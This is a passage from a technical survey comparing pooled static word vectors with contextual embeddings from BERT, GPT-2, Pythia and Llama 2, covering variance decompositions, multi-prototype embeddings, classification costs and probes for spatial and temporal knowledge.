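If all the vectors had the same length, these shares would also be the two tokens' approximate self-similarities, by the derivation above. Both shares are far above 5 percent, but they include the part common to all tokens, so they overstate what the mean captures about the word itself.

The two tokens have almost the same total, as is typical in the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa. Both models rescale each vector at the end of every layer, which keeps its length within a narrow range. A token whose vectors vary a lot must therefore have a short mean. In the middle layer of the larger RoBERTa, the fit is nearly perfect, and each extra unit in the squared length of the mean goes with 1.008 units less variance. GPT-2 rescales at a different point, and the relation is much looser. Frequent tokens tend to have short means and large variances.

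The length of a pooled BERT or RoBERTa vector is therefore informative, although cosine similarity ignores it. A short vector is a sign that the word's occurrences differ widely. Anyone building a pooled table can also compute the variance itself with almost no extra computation, by keeping a running average of the squared lengths of each word's vectors and subtracting the squared length of the word's average vector at the end.

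### The share explained by the word in decoder models

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, give between-word shares for six decoders. Three are Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text. The other three, OPT-BabyLM models, were trained for 20 passes over a corpus of 100 million words of the kind available to children. The researchers selected 78 words, such as "walk", that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in a test text of 41,095 English sentences with grammatical labels.

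They took the hidden state at each word's last subword and divided every coordinate by its standard deviation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one component holds 91.6 percent of the variance in the largest of the three Pythia models, even with first positions excluded, so without this scaling a split of the variance could describe little more than that component.

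The second column of the table shows the percentage of the variation in the deepest layer that one vector per word can explain. The third shows the percentage that separate vectors for the noun and the verb can explain, calculated by adding up the components that Houghton and colleagues list.

| Model | One vector per word | One per word and part of speech | Remainder, specific to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
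| OPT-BabyLM, 125 million parameters | 36.3 | 43.6 | 56.4 |
| OPT-BabyLM, 350 million | 31.2 | 38.4 | 61.6 |
| OPT-BabyLM, 1.3 billion | 25.8 | 30.5 | 69.5 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 22.4 | 32.4 | 67.6 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 20.3 | 30.9 | 69.1 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 18.8 | 28.0 | 72.0 |

For a second set of 49 nouns, which occur both as subjects and as objects, one vector per word explains between 24.9 and 38.4 percent of the variation. So a static vector captures less than half of the variation in these last layers, but several times more than 5 percent.

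Giving a word separate vectors for its noun and verb uses, as Xue and colleagues did for skip-gram, adds 5 to 11 points. Most of the gain comes from what is specific to each word's use as a verb, and less from what all verbs share. Houghton and colleagues found almost none of this word-specific difference in the input layer, but it grows in deeper layers.

The shares probably understate what a static vector captures for an ordinary word. The researchers chose words that switch between grammatical classes, which excluded words like "winked". They also report these percentages only for the deepest layer, where context seems to matter most, judging by Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's results. That layer is also a poor choice for a distilled table. But the share falls with model size in both families, and the largest model tested has 1.4 billion parameters, so the figure for a current large model could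 be even lower.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured variance within tokens in larger decoders, but grouped each hidden state by the token that comes next. In "the tenants filed a suit", the state at "a" counts as an occurrence of "suit". Across 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 79 to 91 percent of the variance lies within tokens (69 percent in the largest GPT-2). These figures are not comparable with the table above because they measure how much a state near the output depends on the word the model is about to predict, which is irrelevant to a distilled embedding table. They do show that the split can remain stable as models grow, with no consistent trend between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

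### A lookup table inside a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders give indirect evidence of how much of a hidden state a token's fixed vector can supply. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it to find interpretable parts in a model's states. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) noticed that many dictionary entries merely reproduced common tokens. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the entries in one widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 do this.

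They therefore added a static table with one vector per token:

approximation = sum of a few dictionary vectors + constant + row(token)

Each row starts as the token's hidden state with no context except a start marker, and training then adjusts it. The dictionary no longer has to represent the token itself, so it can specialise in what the context adds.

At layer 8 of the small 12-layer GPT-2, the version with the table reached the same accuracy with about 25 percent fewer dictionary vectors per state. It also trained six to ten times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm then replaced the hidden states of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia with the approximations and measured how much the model's prediction error rose.

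| Pythia layer | Increase without the table | Increase with the table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The table helps at all three depths but proportionally less in later layers, which is consistent with the word accounting for a smaller share of the variance there. The comparison somewhat favours the table, because it adds one more vector to every sum. The Pythia runs were also short, at 70 million training tokens. The gains can't be converted into a share of variance, because the dictionary without a table can also represent tokens, but less efficiently.

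### Do a word's occurrences form a cluster?

If the word explains only a fifth to a third of the variation, one might expect the occurrences of different words to mix. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, tested this in the last layer of BERT-large, using literary texts and treating each subword as a word. For every occurrence they computed a silhouette score,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

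where a is the distance to the mean of the occurrence's own word and b is the distance to the nearest mean of any other word. A positive score means that the occurrence is closest to its own word's mean.

The median score was 0.08, so a word's own mean was typically only about 8 percent closer than the nearest alternative. The score was negative for 25.9 percent of occurrences, and 10 percent of words had a negative score at every occurrence. Frequent words and words with many dictionary definitions scored lower. Words with a single meaning also had many negative scores, so multiple meanings can't be the whole reason.

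Words can be easy to tell apart even when their silhouette scores are low but positive. Suppose the within-word variance is 0.7, spread evenly over 1,000 directions, and the nearest other mean is 0.3 away. Then an occurrence's distance to its own word's mean, a, is about √0.7, or 0.84, and its distance to the other mean, b, is about √0.79, or 0.89, which gives a silhouette of 0.06. Along the line between the two means, the occurrences have a standard deviation of only √0.0007, or 0.026. Practically none would be closer to the other mean, because that would take a deviation of more than 0.15 towards it, almost six standard deviations. A quarter of BERT's occurrences are closer to another word's mean, which suggests that their variation is far from even and that much of it lies in directions that also separate words.

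A word's mean vector is still a good static embedding. Mickus and colleagues averaged the same last-layer vectors for each word and compared the cosines between these averages with the human ratings in MEN. The correlation was 0.705 on the 2,290 pairs with vectors for both words, compared with 0.669 for a word2vec table trained on a collection of books with BERT's tokenization. Both results can hold because averaging reduces the within-word variance. If the between-word variance is 0.3 and the within-word variance is 0.7, a word's identity accounts for 30 percent of the variation among single occurrences, but about 96 percent among averages over 50 sentences.

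## What averaging a word's uses throws away

Averaging a word's contextual vectors removes the variation among them, which makes different words easier to tell apart. Much of that variation comes from word order, phrasing and neighbouring words, and has little to do with what the word means. But some of it reflects the word's rarer senses and is worth keeping. Tables that store several vectors per word agree better with human similarity ratings than tables that store one.

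### How the commonest sense takes over

Suppose a share p of a word's occurrences have one sense and the rest have another, and the two senses have the mean vectors a and b. The pooled vector is then

p a + (1 − p) b

As an invented example, let the lawsuit sense of "suit" be (1, 0) and the garment sense (0, 1).

| Share of lawsuits | Pooled vector | Cosine with lawsuit sense | Cosine with garment sense |
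|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60% | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 80% | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 95% | (0.95, 0.05) | 1.00 | 0.05 |

If one occurrence in five is about clothes, the averaged vector still points in almost the same direction as the lawsuit sense. Real senses are usually somewhat similar, which reduces the effect. If the two senses have a cosine of 0.5, the values in the 80 percent row of the table become 0.98 for the lawsuit sense and 0.65 for the clothing sense. The balance also depends on the corpus, and a vector averaged over uses in fashion magazines would be closer to the clothing sense.

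The within-word variance splits in a similar way:

within-word variance = p (1 − p) ‖a − b‖² + average variance within each sense

In the example, the first term is 0.5 when the two senses are equally common, 0.32 when one sense accounts for 80 percent of uses, and 0.095 when it accounts for 95 percent. A rare sense therefore has little effect on the variance either, so a word with low variance can still have more than one meaning.

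### Keeping several vectors per word

A bishop is like a rabbi because both are clergy, and like a rook because both are chess pieces. Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, argue that people decide how to compare two words based on the pair itself, and that a single vector per word cannot capture this. They therefore gave each word several vectors, known as multi-prototype embeddings.

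They took up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus, ran BERT-base on them and grouped each word's contextual vectors with K-means. This procedure starts with K centre points, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors and repeats until the groups settle. The K centres are the word's prototypes. The similarity of two words is the highest cosine between any prototype of one and any prototype of the other:

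MaxSim(w, v) = max cos(c(j, w), c(k, v))

where c(j, w) is the jth prototype of w, and the maximum runs over all j and k. If "suit" has the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), it gets a similarity of 1 with a "jacket" at (0, 1) and also with a "complaint" at (1, 0). The pooled vector from the 80 percent row gets 0.24 and 0.97. Averaging over all pairs of prototypes instead of taking the maximum did worse on every test.

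To avoid choosing K, Chronis and Erk also pooled the prototypes from every K between 1 and 9, which gives 45 vectors per word. The next table compares the scores of these vectors with the best published scores they found for static tables trained on plain text. YP-130 is a set of 130 verb pairs rated for relatedness.

| Test | Best static table | 45 vectors per word |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
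| SimVerb-3500 | 0.364 | 0.528 |
| WordSim-353, similarity portion | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| WordSim-353, all pairs | 0.738 | 0.741 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness portion | 0.681 | 0.653 |
| MEN | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| YP-130 | 0.535 | 0.711 |

The prototypes score higher on all three similarity tests, by a wide margin on verbs. Results on relatedness are mixed, with a large gain on YP-130, small losses on MEN and the relatedness portion of WordSim-353, and a tie on WordSim-353 as a whole. The static scores come from several papers with different training text, so small differences mean little. The prototypes also score higher than distilled tables on SimLex-999, where the best table that Gupta and Jaggi trained reaches about 0.57 with one vector per word.

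Using several prototypes per word instead of a single mean also changes which layer works best. Bommasani and colleagues mostly got their best BERT-base scores from the first few layers, whereas the prototypes do best on similarity in the eighth to tenth of BERT's twelve layers and on relatedness in the last. Sampling noise can't explain this, because with 100 sentences and five clusters, each prototype averages only about 20 occurrences, and such small samples should hurt late layers most. More likely, late layers separate a word's uses in a way that matters to human judgements, and a single mean loses that separation. In the third to eighth layers, though, clustering lowered the scores on MEN.

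The clusters only partly match dictionary senses. For "asylum", most occurrences concern political refuge, and a smaller cluster concerns psychiatric institutions, the sense close to "madhouse". The clusters for "river" are the natural feature, names of rivers, and modifiers as in "river warden". People rate the similarity of "cat" and "lion" at 6.75 out of 10. A single vector per word predicts 5.79, and seven prototypes predict 6.33. MaxSim selects a cluster of lions that are tamed or lie down like lambs, and a cluster of cats with no obvious theme. It leaves out cats as pets, lions as wild animals and the phrase "the lion's share". So part of the gain comes from excluding names and idioms that would otherwise shift the mean.

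Scores rise as the number of clusters, K, increases to somewhere between five and nine, then slowly fall. As K grows, some clusters contain only one or two unusual occurrences, and any two words become more likely to have a pair of prototypes that happen to be close.

*A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) uses prototypes of this kind, five per word from up to 200 occurrences, alongside plain averages. It learns a map from these vectors to features that people associate with words, then applies the map to single occurrences. It can do this because averages, prototypes and single occurrences are all vectors in the same BERT space.

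The spread around the prototypes also carries some information. For the 1,028 words in SimLex-999, Chronis and Erk compared the average distance between occurrences in the same cluster with ratings of how concrete each word is. In the later layers, the occurrences of abstract words tend to be more spread out. The correlation between spread and concreteness reaches −0.264, which is real but weak, and it is positive in the early layers. A table of means does not directly record this spread.

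### Thirty-four semantic classes

Similarity tests don't show whether a merged vector still contains traces of a word's rarer meanings. Zhao and colleagues tested this using Wikipedia text in which each annotated occurrence of a word is labeled with one of 34 broad classes, such as person, location, food, art and living thing. "Airheads" is labeled as food where it names a candy and as art where it names a film. The test set has 44,250 words and 77,706 word-class pairs, an average of about 1.8 classes per word.

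Zhao and colleagues trained a small neural network for each class to answer yes or no. With one vector per word, the network predicts whether the word can belong to the class at all, so the vector for "airheads" should produce a yes for both food and art. The appendix to their paper, *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations* (2020), reports F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1. They number BERT's layers from 0, but the tables below number them from 1.

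| One vector per word | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.267 |
| fastText | 0.626 |
| BERT input embeddings | 0.652 |
| GloVe | 0.680 |
| Pooled BERT, layer 1 | 0.744 |
| Skip-gram trained on the test's own corpus | 0.787 |
| Pooled BERT, layer 12 | 0.806 |
| Pooled BERT, layer 11 | 0.808 |

BERT's input embeddings score about as well as GloVe and fastText, and the pooled vectors from layers 10 and 11 score best. A single average can therefore preserve much about several meanings. The vector for "suit", for example, can reflect the lawsuit sense in some of its hundreds of coordinates and the clothing sense in others, and a classifier can learn which coordinates to use for each. Cosine similarity combines all the coordinates into one number, which loses most of this information.

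Pooled BERT's 0.128 lead over GloVe overstates the benefit of using BERT, because skip-gram trained on the same Wikipedia text closes 0.107 of the gap. Many of the test words are names or phrases, and words missing from GloVe's vocabulary got random vectors. The remaining lead of 0.021 over skip-gram is small but much larger than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.001.

Pooled BERT may have had another advantage. Zhao and colleagues used at most 100 sentences for each combination of word and class. If they averaged over that sample, "apple" the fruit could count as much as Apple the company, while skip-gram learned from text with the classes in their natural proportions. A table pooled from ordinary text would lean more towards each word's most common class.

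With contextual vectors, the networks classify each occurrence of a word separately, for example by whether "airheads" is a food in a given sentence. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues averaged the fixed vectors of all the words in the sentence, giving a bag-of-words representation that ignores word order.

| Vectors for one occurrence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Average of random vectors in the sentence | 0.630 |
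| BERT, layer 1 | 0.645 |
| Average of BERT input embeddings | 0.670 |
| Average of fastText vectors | 0.707 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 0.737 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 0.810 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.831 |

The paper reports BERT's performance as almost 85 percent, but the best figure in the appendix is 0.836 on development data and 0.831 on test data. That is 0.16 above the average of BERT's input embeddings and 0.12 above the average of fastText vectors. Random vectors do surprisingly well because each one still identifies its word, and the networks can learn which words tend to appear with mentions of food or films.

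The 0.023 difference between 0.808 and 0.831 doesn't measure how much using the sentence adds, because the two scores come from different tests. Only the contextual vectors have to produce a no for food when "Airheads" is the film. But their scoring is lenient, since a combination counts as correct if the network is right in at least half of its sentences. "Airheads" as art has 47 sentences, so 24 are enough. A network that was right 60 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass there about 92 percent of the time. The contextual networks also learned from 2.2 million occurrences instead of 35,399 words.

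Zhao and colleagues suggest that BERT may succeed mainly because of the quality of its learned representations, more than its use of the surrounding sentence. Their two sets of scores can't show whether this is true, because nobody knows how large the difference would be if both kinds of vector were given the same test.

Most of the information the networks use comes from nearby words. When BERT saw only the word itself, every layer did badly. Adding two and then four words on each side brought most of the improvement, and more context helped little. In "The Azande speak Zande", the two words before "Zande" include "speak", which is enough to show that Zande is a language here and not a people. Part-of-speech tagging follows the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 0.886 without context to 0.973 with two words on each side and 0.977 with the whole sentence.

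The networks still failed on two kinds of sentences. Some contain words that BERT splits into many pieces. For example, it cuts "glutamate" into four pieces and the neighbouring "neurotransmitters" into six, and the networks missed that "glutamate" belonged to biology. Other sentences contain too little evidence, such as one about an actor who "had been in Goodfellas".

### Variation without a change of meaning

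Ambiguity can't be the main source of within-word variance. Ethayarajh found that the embeddings of function words such as "the" and "of" vary most, although these words have few senses.

All the words in a sentence share some of this variation. Ethayarajh also measured how close the vectors in a sentence are to their mean. In ELMo, they move closer together in higher layers. In BERT, they generally move apart but remain more alike than the vectors of random words, while in GPT-2 they are no more alike than those of random words. In ELMo and BERT, the vector for "suit" therefore contains some information about the sentence that its neighbours' vectors also contain. Averaging over many sentences removes most of this shared information, which improves a table of word meanings.

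Mahajan and colleagues measured how far different changes to a sentence move a word's vector. They picked 1,200 words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences with each word, then nine kinds of variation on them. Some variations replaced one other word with a synonym or antonym. Others turned the whole sentence into a question, paraphrased it, reordered its words, or used the chosen word in a different sense. The table gives the average angle, in degrees, between the word's last-layer vector in the original sentence and in the variations. SBERT and SimCSE are sentence encoders, and the other two models are decoders.

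| Change | Llama 3 | OLMo | SBERT | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word replaced by a synonym | 15.3 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| Another word replaced by its opposite | 22.9 | 25.1 | 18.5 | 22.3 |
| Negation added | 30.4 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 29.1 |
| Turned into an exclamation | 38.7 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
| Turned into a question | 39.5 | 44.0 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 43.2 | 26.1 | 25.0 |
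| Turned into the passive | 43.7 | 46.9 | 20.2 | 18.1 |
| Words shuffled or swapped | 52.9 | 48.0 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| Word used in a different sense | 55.6 | 63.6 | 46.3 | 54.6 |

In all four models, a word's vector moves furthest when the word takes a new sense, but it also moves a long way when the sentence is paraphrased and the word keeps its meaning. In Llama 3, the squared distance between vectors of length 1 (2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them) is roughly 0.87 for a new sense and 0.45 for a paraphrase. Sentences with a new sense also differ in topic and wording. If these differences move the vector at least as much as a paraphrase does, the sense itself accounts for at most about half of the 0.87. In SBERT, it accounts for at most about two thirds of the corresponding distance.

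In Llama 3, shuffling the sentence moves the word's vector nearly as far as changing the word's sense does. This may be partly because shuffling can put the word near the start of the sentence, where a decoder has almost no earlier text to use. In every other test with a decoder, the researchers tried to place the changes before the word so that they could affect its vector. The sentence encoders' vectors change far less with word order and grammatical form, presumably because their training rewards similar vectors for texts with similar meanings.

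Mahajan and colleagues used the last layer and did not correct the angles for anisotropy, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between models. The sentences are synthetic and all in English.

They also found that the angle between a word's vector in isolation and its vectors in sentences averages 70 to 88 degrees in Llama 2, depending on the test, and 45 to 56 degrees in SBERT. They count a large angle as a strength because it shows that the model responds to context. But it is a drawback for anyone building a table of static embeddings, because Llama 2's last-layer vector for a lone word points in a very different direction from the sentence vectors it is meant to replace.

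Spelling also affects contextual vectors. In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) replaced one random letter in each of 68,725 words and compared the last-layer vectors before and after. BERT, for example, splits "contenders" into two tokens but "contelders" into three different ones. The paper measures similarity by the Spearman correlation between the vectors' coordinates, because outlier dimensions kept some models' cosines near 1 regardless of the change. For words that are normally a single token, the correlation averaged about 0.5, even with 100 words of identical context. It was close to 1 for words of many tokens, because changing one letter leaves most of their tokens intact.

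This result shows that contextual vectors depend heavily on which tokens a word consists of, but it doesn't support Matthews and colleagues' interpretation that the word loses 40 to 60 percent of its semantic identity. A correlation between coordinates doesn't measure how much meaning is lost, and the study gives no baseline for two unrelated words or for one word in two sentences. It is also reasonable for a model to represent an unfamiliar string differently, since the string may be a name.

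Averaging the contextual vectors of a word such as "contenders" keeps whatever they encode about its spelling and tokens, because these are the same in every occurrence. The mean thus retains some information unrelated to meaning while merging senses that people consider distinct.

### What a mean cannot record

The mean is only one property of a set of vectors, so different sets can have the same mean. In this invented example, four words, each with four occurrences, all get the row (3, 3).

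| Occurrences | Variance of each coordinate | Correlation between coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3) | 0 | – |
| (4, 4), (4, 4), (2, 2), (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 2), (4, 2), (2, 4), (2, 4) | 1 | −1 |
| (4, 4), (4, 2), (2, 4), (2, 2) | 1 | 0 |

The first word never varies, the second and third each have two distinct uses, and the fourth has four. The variance distinguishes the first word from the others, but only the correlation between the coordinates distinguishes the other three from one another. For BERT-base, storing all the variances and correlations would take 295,296 numbers per word instead of 768. A few prototypes preserve the main groups with far fewer numbers.

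Whether such losses matter in practice depends on how often different sets of vectors have nearly the same mean. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this for whole texts, where the mean runs over all the tokens of one text. For two texts whose means have length 1, they compute

collapse = (1 − M) C

where M is a quarter of the squared distance between the two means, and C measures how much the spreads differ. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, C is a quarter of the sum of squared differences between their standard deviations, and the general formula also takes correlations into account. The score is 0 if the means are as far apart as possible or the spreads are identical. It approaches 1 if the means coincide while the spreads differ greatly.

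Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the average was 0.396 for BERT. It was much lower for sentence encoders built from BERT: 0.193 for a version of SimCSE, 0.029 for E5-base and 0.018 for GTE-base. One encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, had a higher average than the model it was built from (0.313 compared with 0.242). Across the twelve models, lower averages correlated with better results on the MTEB benchmark (−0.678). Eight of the twelve are fine-tuned encoders and four are the models they started from, so much of this correlation may simply reflect the difference between the two groups.

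Fine-tuned encoders lose little from averaging because the tokens of a text lie close together in their later layers. In GTE-base, the spread of tokens around their mean, relative to the mean's length, shrinks almost to zero by the last layer. Hara and colleagues think that fine-tuning encourages this because it scores only the mean, which rewards tokens that all carry the information the mean should contain.

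This reassuring result does not extend to averages over a word's uses, and may even imply the opposite for them. If all the tokens of a text have nearly the same vector, the vector at "suit" is close to the vector of the entire text. The vectors for "suit" in a court report and a fashion column would then be about as far apart as the vectors of the two texts. Wada and colleagues build their table from such last-layer states of GTE-base, so each row they start from is probably close to an average of the sentences that contain the word. That may be useful for representing sentences, but it merges many different contexts into one vector.

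### The cost in sentence classification

Sentence classification shows how much performance a table loses in practice. Gupta and Jaggi compared their X2Static tables with the teacher models on six tasks, including classifying the sentiment of reviews and the type of answer a question needs. The F1 score here is the average of the scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

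| Vectors | Average F1 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 66.1 | 78.1 |
| Pooled BERT | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| Table trained from BERT | 68.1 | 79.9 |
| Table trained from RoBERTa | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Table trained from GPT-2 | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Sentence encoder from BERT, frozen | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| Sentence encoder from RoBERTa, frozen | 72.7 | 82.1 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.4 | 87.4 |
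| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 77.8 | 85.1 |

The teachers outscore the tables distilled from them by 10 to 15 points in F1, but only 6 to 8 points in accuracy. For BERT, nearly two thirds of the F1 gap comes from two tasks with more than two classes. In classifying questions by type, the table has an F1 of 51.8 and BERT 77.6, but their accuracies are 89.2 and 94.7, so BERT's advantage is mostly on the rarer types. In classifying opinions as positive or negative, the F1 gap is only 2.1 points.

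Merging a word's uses is only one of several possible causes. Gupta and Jaggi fine-tuned all of the teachers' layers on each task, but they kept the tables fixed and trained only a small network on top of them. Fine-tuning can change hidden states drastically. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech, their existing class detectors' scores on its last layer fell from 0.835 to 0.072. Newly trained detectors scored 0.735, so most of the information was still there in a different form.

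The teacher models can also use word order across a whole sentence. The network on top of the embedding tables processes only three neighbouring words at a time and keeps the strongest response of each of its 100 filters. It can learn that "not very good" is negative, but it can't connect a "not" with a word ten places later.

The results for frozen sentence encoders suggest that fine-tuning matters a lot. These encoders use the whole sentence, including its word order, but only the linear classifier on top of them is trained. The encoder built from BERT beats the BERT table by 1.6 points in average F1 but trails it by 0.8 in average accuracy. On question types, its accuracy is 72.2 percent, far below the table's 89.2. The encoder built from RoBERTa beats its table on both averages, by 5.0 and 2.7 points respectively. These comparisons are still uneven, because each encoder reduces the sentence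 to one vector before classification, while the network on the tables receives a vector for every word. To isolate the loss from merging a word's uses, one would have to give that same network the contextual vectors of a frozen teacher, which Gupta and Jaggi did not do.

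## What contextual models add beyond fixed word vectors

What contextual models add differs from what a pooled vector lacks, for two reasons. First, a contextual model may also encode more about words in general, and pooling keeps that gain. Second, a program with a static table can look up more than one word per sentence. Pooling the uses of "suit" loses the difference between lawsuits and clothes, but in "the tenants filed a suit", the program can also look up "tenants" and "filed", whose rows point towards the legal sense.

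### Two gains

A contextual model can gain from better knowledge about word types and from interpreting each word in its sentence. Suppose that on one task a classical table like GloVe scores a, a pooled table scores b and the contextual vectors score c. Then

c − a = (b − a) + (c − b)

where b − a estimates the gain in knowledge about word types and c − b the gain from interpretation.

Suppose a classical table scores 60, static vectors pooled from a contextual model score 70, and the contextual model itself scores 80. Pooling loses 10 points, but the contextual model adds 20 points over the classical table. If averaging the classical vectors of all the words in the sentence scores 75, only 5 of those 20 points require anything beyond fixed vectors. The semantic class and sentence classification results in the previous section don't provide real values for these scores, because the systems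 there differed in their tests or their training.

Even b − a doesn't measure what a model encodes about a word without context. BERT computes each of the averaged vectors from a whole sentence, so if "filed" often comes before "suit", the mean vector for "suit" reflects that. A pooled vector therefore summarises a word's contexts, as a GloVe row does, but it is built from hidden states instead of counts. When a pooled table beats GloVe, context may well be the reason.

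### Places and dates from classical word vectors

Testing what contextual models add therefore requires a baseline built without any contextual model. In 2026, such a baseline became available for some widely discussed results about the world knowledge encoded in language models.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2 and took the hidden state at each name's last token. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a place's coordinates or a person's year of death as a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. The weights W minimise

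‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A has one hidden state per row, Y holds the true values and λ penalises large weights. On names held out from the fitting, the probes explained about 90 percent of the variance in coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have the basic ingredients of a world model, meaning a representation of what texts describe and not just of how words occur in them.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with classical static vectors, keeping the same names, training and test split, and type of probe. Barenholtz represented each name as the average of its words' vectors. The Llama 2 figures come from Gurnee and Tegmark.

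| Vectors | Place coordinates, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Static vectors thus explain about half of the variance. To see how, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name changes with the place's position. The GloVe vectors for names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", those for western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and those for southern places are closer to "dengue". A probe can combine many such associations to predict coordinates, even though none of these words specifies a coordinate.

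Llama 2's lead is still large, and it must come from how the layers combine the parts of a name and what they have stored about the place or person it refers to. It doesn't come from interpreting names in sentences, because the model received each name by itself, and Gurnee and Tegmark found that adding a question about the place's latitude and longitude made little or no difference. It doesn't come from better input embeddings either, because when Barenholtz averaged Llama 2's input embeddings over all the tokens of a name, they did about as well as the classical vectors. Of the two gains, this is closer to better knowledge about types than to interpretation.

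### A map or a list of countries

A probe could predict coordinates well even if a hidden state encoded only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn each country's average position and assign it to every place there. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position is, so guessing scores 0.5. For the largest Llama 2 model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Plots suggested that the probe put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real spatial representation.

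Barenholtz found that differences between countries account for 96 percent of the variance in latitude and 97 percent in longitude, and differences between centuries account for 99.6 percent of the variance in year of death. A high R² therefore mostly reflects correct sorting into countries and centuries. To test for finer knowledge, Barenholtz subtracted each country's or century's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what remained. The correlations were low, and Barenholtz concludes that Llama 2's advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations should also improve.

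But low correlations within a group are also what a blurred map or timeline would produce. Suppose each prediction is the true value plus random error of the same typical size everywhere. If u is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

√( u / (u + (1 − R²)/R²) )

This formula is not in the paper, but its inputs are. The table compares its results with the correlations that Barenholtz measured.

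| Model | Year, within century: expected / measured | Latitude, within country: expected / measured | Longitude, within country: expected / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 |

For dates, the measured values almost exactly match those expected from a blurred timeline. The median error is 95 years even for Llama 2, so its predictions are hardly any use for ordering people who died in the same century, and the test can't distinguish a timeline from a list of centuries. For places, every model's values are below those expected from a blurred map, which supports Barenholtz's view that the probes rely heavily on countries. Llama 2 comes closest to the expected values, and GloVe is furthest away.

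Barenholtz also removed from the hidden states everything that a place's country could linearly predict, and the probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less. This is weaker evidence against a genuine map than it looks, because hidden states that contained one would fail the same test. Once no linear trace of the country is left, a linear probe can't recover differences between countries, which make up at least 96 percent of the variance.

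After this removal, a new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama 2, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe, which had presumably learned mainly to separate countries. When Barenholtz also removed whatever could be predicted from GloVe, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore encodes a fair amount about positions within countries, and much of it can't be recovered linearly from averaged GloVe vectors.

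When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, every model did worse than predicting the average position of the held-out places. This test is severe because a probe trained without the Americas must predict longitudes west of nearly all its training data. With whole periods held out, Llama 2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors stayed below zero.

### One static vector per place or person

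An average of word vectors can't distinguish San José in Costa Rica from San Jose in California. To measure how much of the gap comes from such ambiguity, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article as well as each word. An article's vector is trained to predict both the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. The people who wrote those links already chose which San José each one refers to.

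Article rows exist for 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the figures. The next table covers only these.

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article row | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
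| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

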